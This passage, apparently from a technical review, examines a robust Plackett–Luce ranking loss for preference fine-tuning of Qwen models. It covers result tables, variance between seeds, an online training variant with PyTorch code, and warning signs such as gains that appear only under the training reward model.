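| | Top-rank, 100% | −0.016 | 0.051 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.333 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| | Near-tie, 40% | 0.365 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
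| | Top-rank, 40% | 0.138 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

With added errors, the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 beat the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss in all 14 comparisons, by 0.018 on average. Without added errors, it did worse in all four comparisons, by 0.010 on average. At ρ = 0.10, it won only 5 of the 14 comparisons with errors and was slightly worse on average, so the benefit depends on choosing the radius ρ accurately.

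On the Qwen3 models, the robust loss improved most on Plackett–Luce when every ranking had a top-rank error. Qwen3-8B then ordered roughly 52% of pairs correctly with DPO, 55% with Plackett–Luce and 57% with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05, so even the best result was not far above guessing. The corrupted rankings still contained useful information. If each lower-ranked response was equally likely to move to first place, their average Kendall correlation with the true rankings was 0.33, because the other three responses kept their order. The Plackett–Luce loss can learn from that order, whereas DPO's chosen–rejected pairs rely more heavily on first place, which probably explains much of the gap between DPO and Plackett–Luce.

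A baseline beat the robust loss in several other cases. DPO did best for Qwen3-0.6B on clean rankings, and plain Plackett–Luce did best for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With top-rank errors in 40% of rankings, KLDPO scored 0.263 on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.251 for the robust loss.

Wu and colleagues also tested the Qwen3 models trained on clean rankings on RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. For Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy was 61.1% with DPO, 61.2% with Plackett–Luce and 62.6% with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 60.9%, 62.0% and 61.96%, in the same order. The robust loss did not obviously reduce average accuracy outside UltraFeedback. However, every model scored below 50% on the harder chat pairs, where the robust loss lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.0% to 43.0%.

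### How much results vary between runs

Wu and colleagues don't report standard deviations, confidence intervals or the number of seeds they used. Six settings appear twice in their tables with different results, which gives some evidence of how much the results vary. The largest gap is for Qwen3-0.6B on clean rankings at ρ = 0.10, where the two results are 0.284 and 0.261. Depending on the table, the robust loss at that radius does worse than the ordinary loss by either 0.004 or 0.030. The results for the other five settings differ by 0.003 to 0.013.

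Across all six, the typical difference is about 0.012. If that reflects ordinary variation between runs, a single gain of 0.006 or 0.008 means very little, while the gains of 0.031 to 0.043 with top-rank errors in every ranking are harder to dismiss. DPO's results on Qwen2.5-7B suggest the variation can be larger. DPO scored 0.365 with near-tie swaps in 40% of rankings and 0.333 without them, and adding errors shouldn't improve a model.

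The 14 wins at ρ = 0.05 are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. They are not fully independent, since the comparisons share models and probably test prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent result. The robust loss therefore seems to help slightly on corrupted rankings. For a developer whose rankings are mostly correct, the harm on clean data may be about as large as this benefit.

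Repeating the runs with different random seeds would give better evidence of whether the robust loss helped. A seed typically controls the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed, and its results changed about twice as much as the test set's sampling error would suggest. In *Learning Where It Matters*, the standard deviation of the win rate over three seeds was 0.5 points for one method and 1.4 for another. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. The variation differs enough between these cases that developers should measure it in their own set-up.

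Using the same seeds for both losses makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the average gain is then the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of seeds. If that standard deviation is 0.012, detecting a true gain of 0.015 four times out of five takes about seven seeds, and detecting a gain of 0.006 as often takes more than 30. The set of corrupted rankings should also change with the seed, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of errors.

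Checking that the seeds work is worthwhile, because a seeding bug can make results look consistent. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a program had never passed the seed to the code that shuffled the data. Three DPO runs with different seeds were therefore identical, and all scored exactly 51.18% on a mathematics test. After a fix, three new runs averaged 49.08%.

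Li also compared plain DPO with 19 other preference losses, using five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%, conservative DPO 50.7%, and a distributionally robust version 50.9%. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, but DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The study is a good reason to doubt small gains from a new loss, but it didn't test robustness, because the training data had no added label errors.

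Thorough tests take less compute with small models. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) trained networks with at most about 260,000 parameters under four kinds of noise or data shift, each at three levels, with ten seeds. A listwise loss had the highest score in 7 of the 12 conditions, although this counts the best of three listwise versions each time. Such tests can eliminate weak ideas, but a network of that size may not memorise errors the way a language model does.

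### When the model writes its own lists

Wu and colleagues also ran an online test, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a frozen reward model ranks them. They extended SAIL (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) from pairs of responses to lists.

Because changing the parameters also changes which lists the model writes, online training needs an extra gradient term. If L(Y) is the loss on a list Y, the gradient of the average loss J for one prompt is

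$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[\nabla L(Y)+L(Y)\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient on the lists the model has written. The second term lowers the probability of responses that appear in lists with a high loss. For responses A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the robust ranking loss at ρ = 0.05 is 0.871 if the reward model ranks them ABC and 2.771 if it ranks them CAB. With CAB, the second term lowers the probability of all three responses, including C, while the first term raises the probability of C because the reward model ranked it first.

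The extra term can easily dominate. The ordinary gradient reaches the log-probabilities through the scores, so it carries a factor of β. At β = 0.05, the ordinary push on C after the ranking CAB is 0.05 × 0.910, or 0.046, whereas the extra term pushes it down with a strength of 2.771. Subtracting the average loss in the batch greatly reduces the noise. Ding and colleagues also gave the extra terms a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 in their best runs. In PyTorch, using the robust loss from before:

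```python
def online_loss(g, logp, rho, weight=0.25):
    # g and logp: scores and log-probabilities, best response first
    loss = robust_loss(g, rho)
    centred = loss.detach() - loss.detach().mean()
    return (loss + weight * centred * logp.sum(-1)).mean()
```

A weight of 1 gives the full gradient, apart from a small correction for including each list in its own batch average. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reverse-KL penalty to the pairwise objective because the original objective isn't guaranteed to have the curvature required for the convergence analysis.

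The table shows the starting model, the ordinary loss and the radius that did best with GPT-4 for each list length. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts.

| Model | Training | Reward model prefers it to the starting model | GPT-4 prefers it to the dataset's chosen answer | GPT-4 prefers it or calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | – | 5.9% | 14.5% |
| | K = 2, ρ = 0 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 15.8% |
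| | K = 2, ρ = 0.02 | 62.9% | 10.2% | 17.8% |
| | K = 4, ρ = 0 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| | K = 4, ρ = 0.02 | 64.1% | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| | K = 2, ρ = 0 | 67.2% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| | K = 2, ρ = 0.05 | 69.5% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
| | K = 4, ρ = 0 | 65.6% | 23.8% | 45.9% |
| | K = 4, ρ = 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.9% | 48.0% |

Without robustness, lists of four did no better than pairs on most of these measures. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which must order six pairs correctly instead of one and often distinguish responses of similar quality. The extra gradient term may contribute too. At the start of training, the loss on a list of four is about 4.6 times the loss on a pair, and the noise from the extra term is about 6.5 times as large unless the program subtracts a baseline.

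Both models did better with the robust loss when trained on lists of four responses. GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-0.6B's answer on about 27 prompts instead of 15, and Qwen3-8B's on 74 instead of 61. The larger model's gain is 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of around 4 points if the two sets of judgements are independent. Picking the best radius after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger.

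Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists more reliable, but the robust loss also helped with pairs. The best robust result with four responses beat the best robust result with two by about one prompt for Qwen3-0.6B and three for Qwen3-8B. If ties in GPT-4's judgments count as successes, two responses did better than four for Qwen3-8B. The results offer some support for using the robust loss in online training, but very little for choosing four responses over two.

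### Signs of failure

One warning sign is that the scores barely move. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the robust policy's loss settled at log 2, which is the loss when two responses have equal scores. The equivalent for a list of K responses is log(K!). The Kendall correlation can't detect this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so the average gap between them is worth recording too. Some shrinkage is normal because the robust loss is meant to limit the gaps, but gaps that stay close to zero are a concern if the ordinary loss separates the same responses.

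A large margin doesn't prove success either. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a version of SAIL that let the model relabel the dataset's own pairs. The average margin was higher than with DPO (4.30 vs. 3.32), but the win rate was lower (36.4% vs. 39.1%).

Another warning sign is a drop in accuracy on clean rankings that exceeds the variation between seeds. It means the robust loss is discarding correct information. The first thing to try is a smaller radius ρ. If the drop remains at ρ = 0.02, the ordinary loss may be the better choice.

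In online training, a gain may appear only when measured by the reward model that supplied the rankings. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B using the ordinary loss with four responses, the reward model preferred the trained model to the starting model on 61.7% of prompts. But GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer exactly as often as it had preferred the starting model's. Five of the experiment's seven measures, including the Kendall correlation, came from the training reward model. Ding and colleagues found a similar discrepancy with the same reward model. Training Llama-3-8B on the reward model's preferences produced the highest reward score, 2,587, and a win rate of 47.2%. Training it on its own preferences produced a score of only 2,051 but a win rate of 50.4%.

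A second reward model is a quick check, but it may share the first one's biases, such as favoring long answers. People can also compare a random sample of answers without knowing which loss produced them, which is slower but catches more problems.
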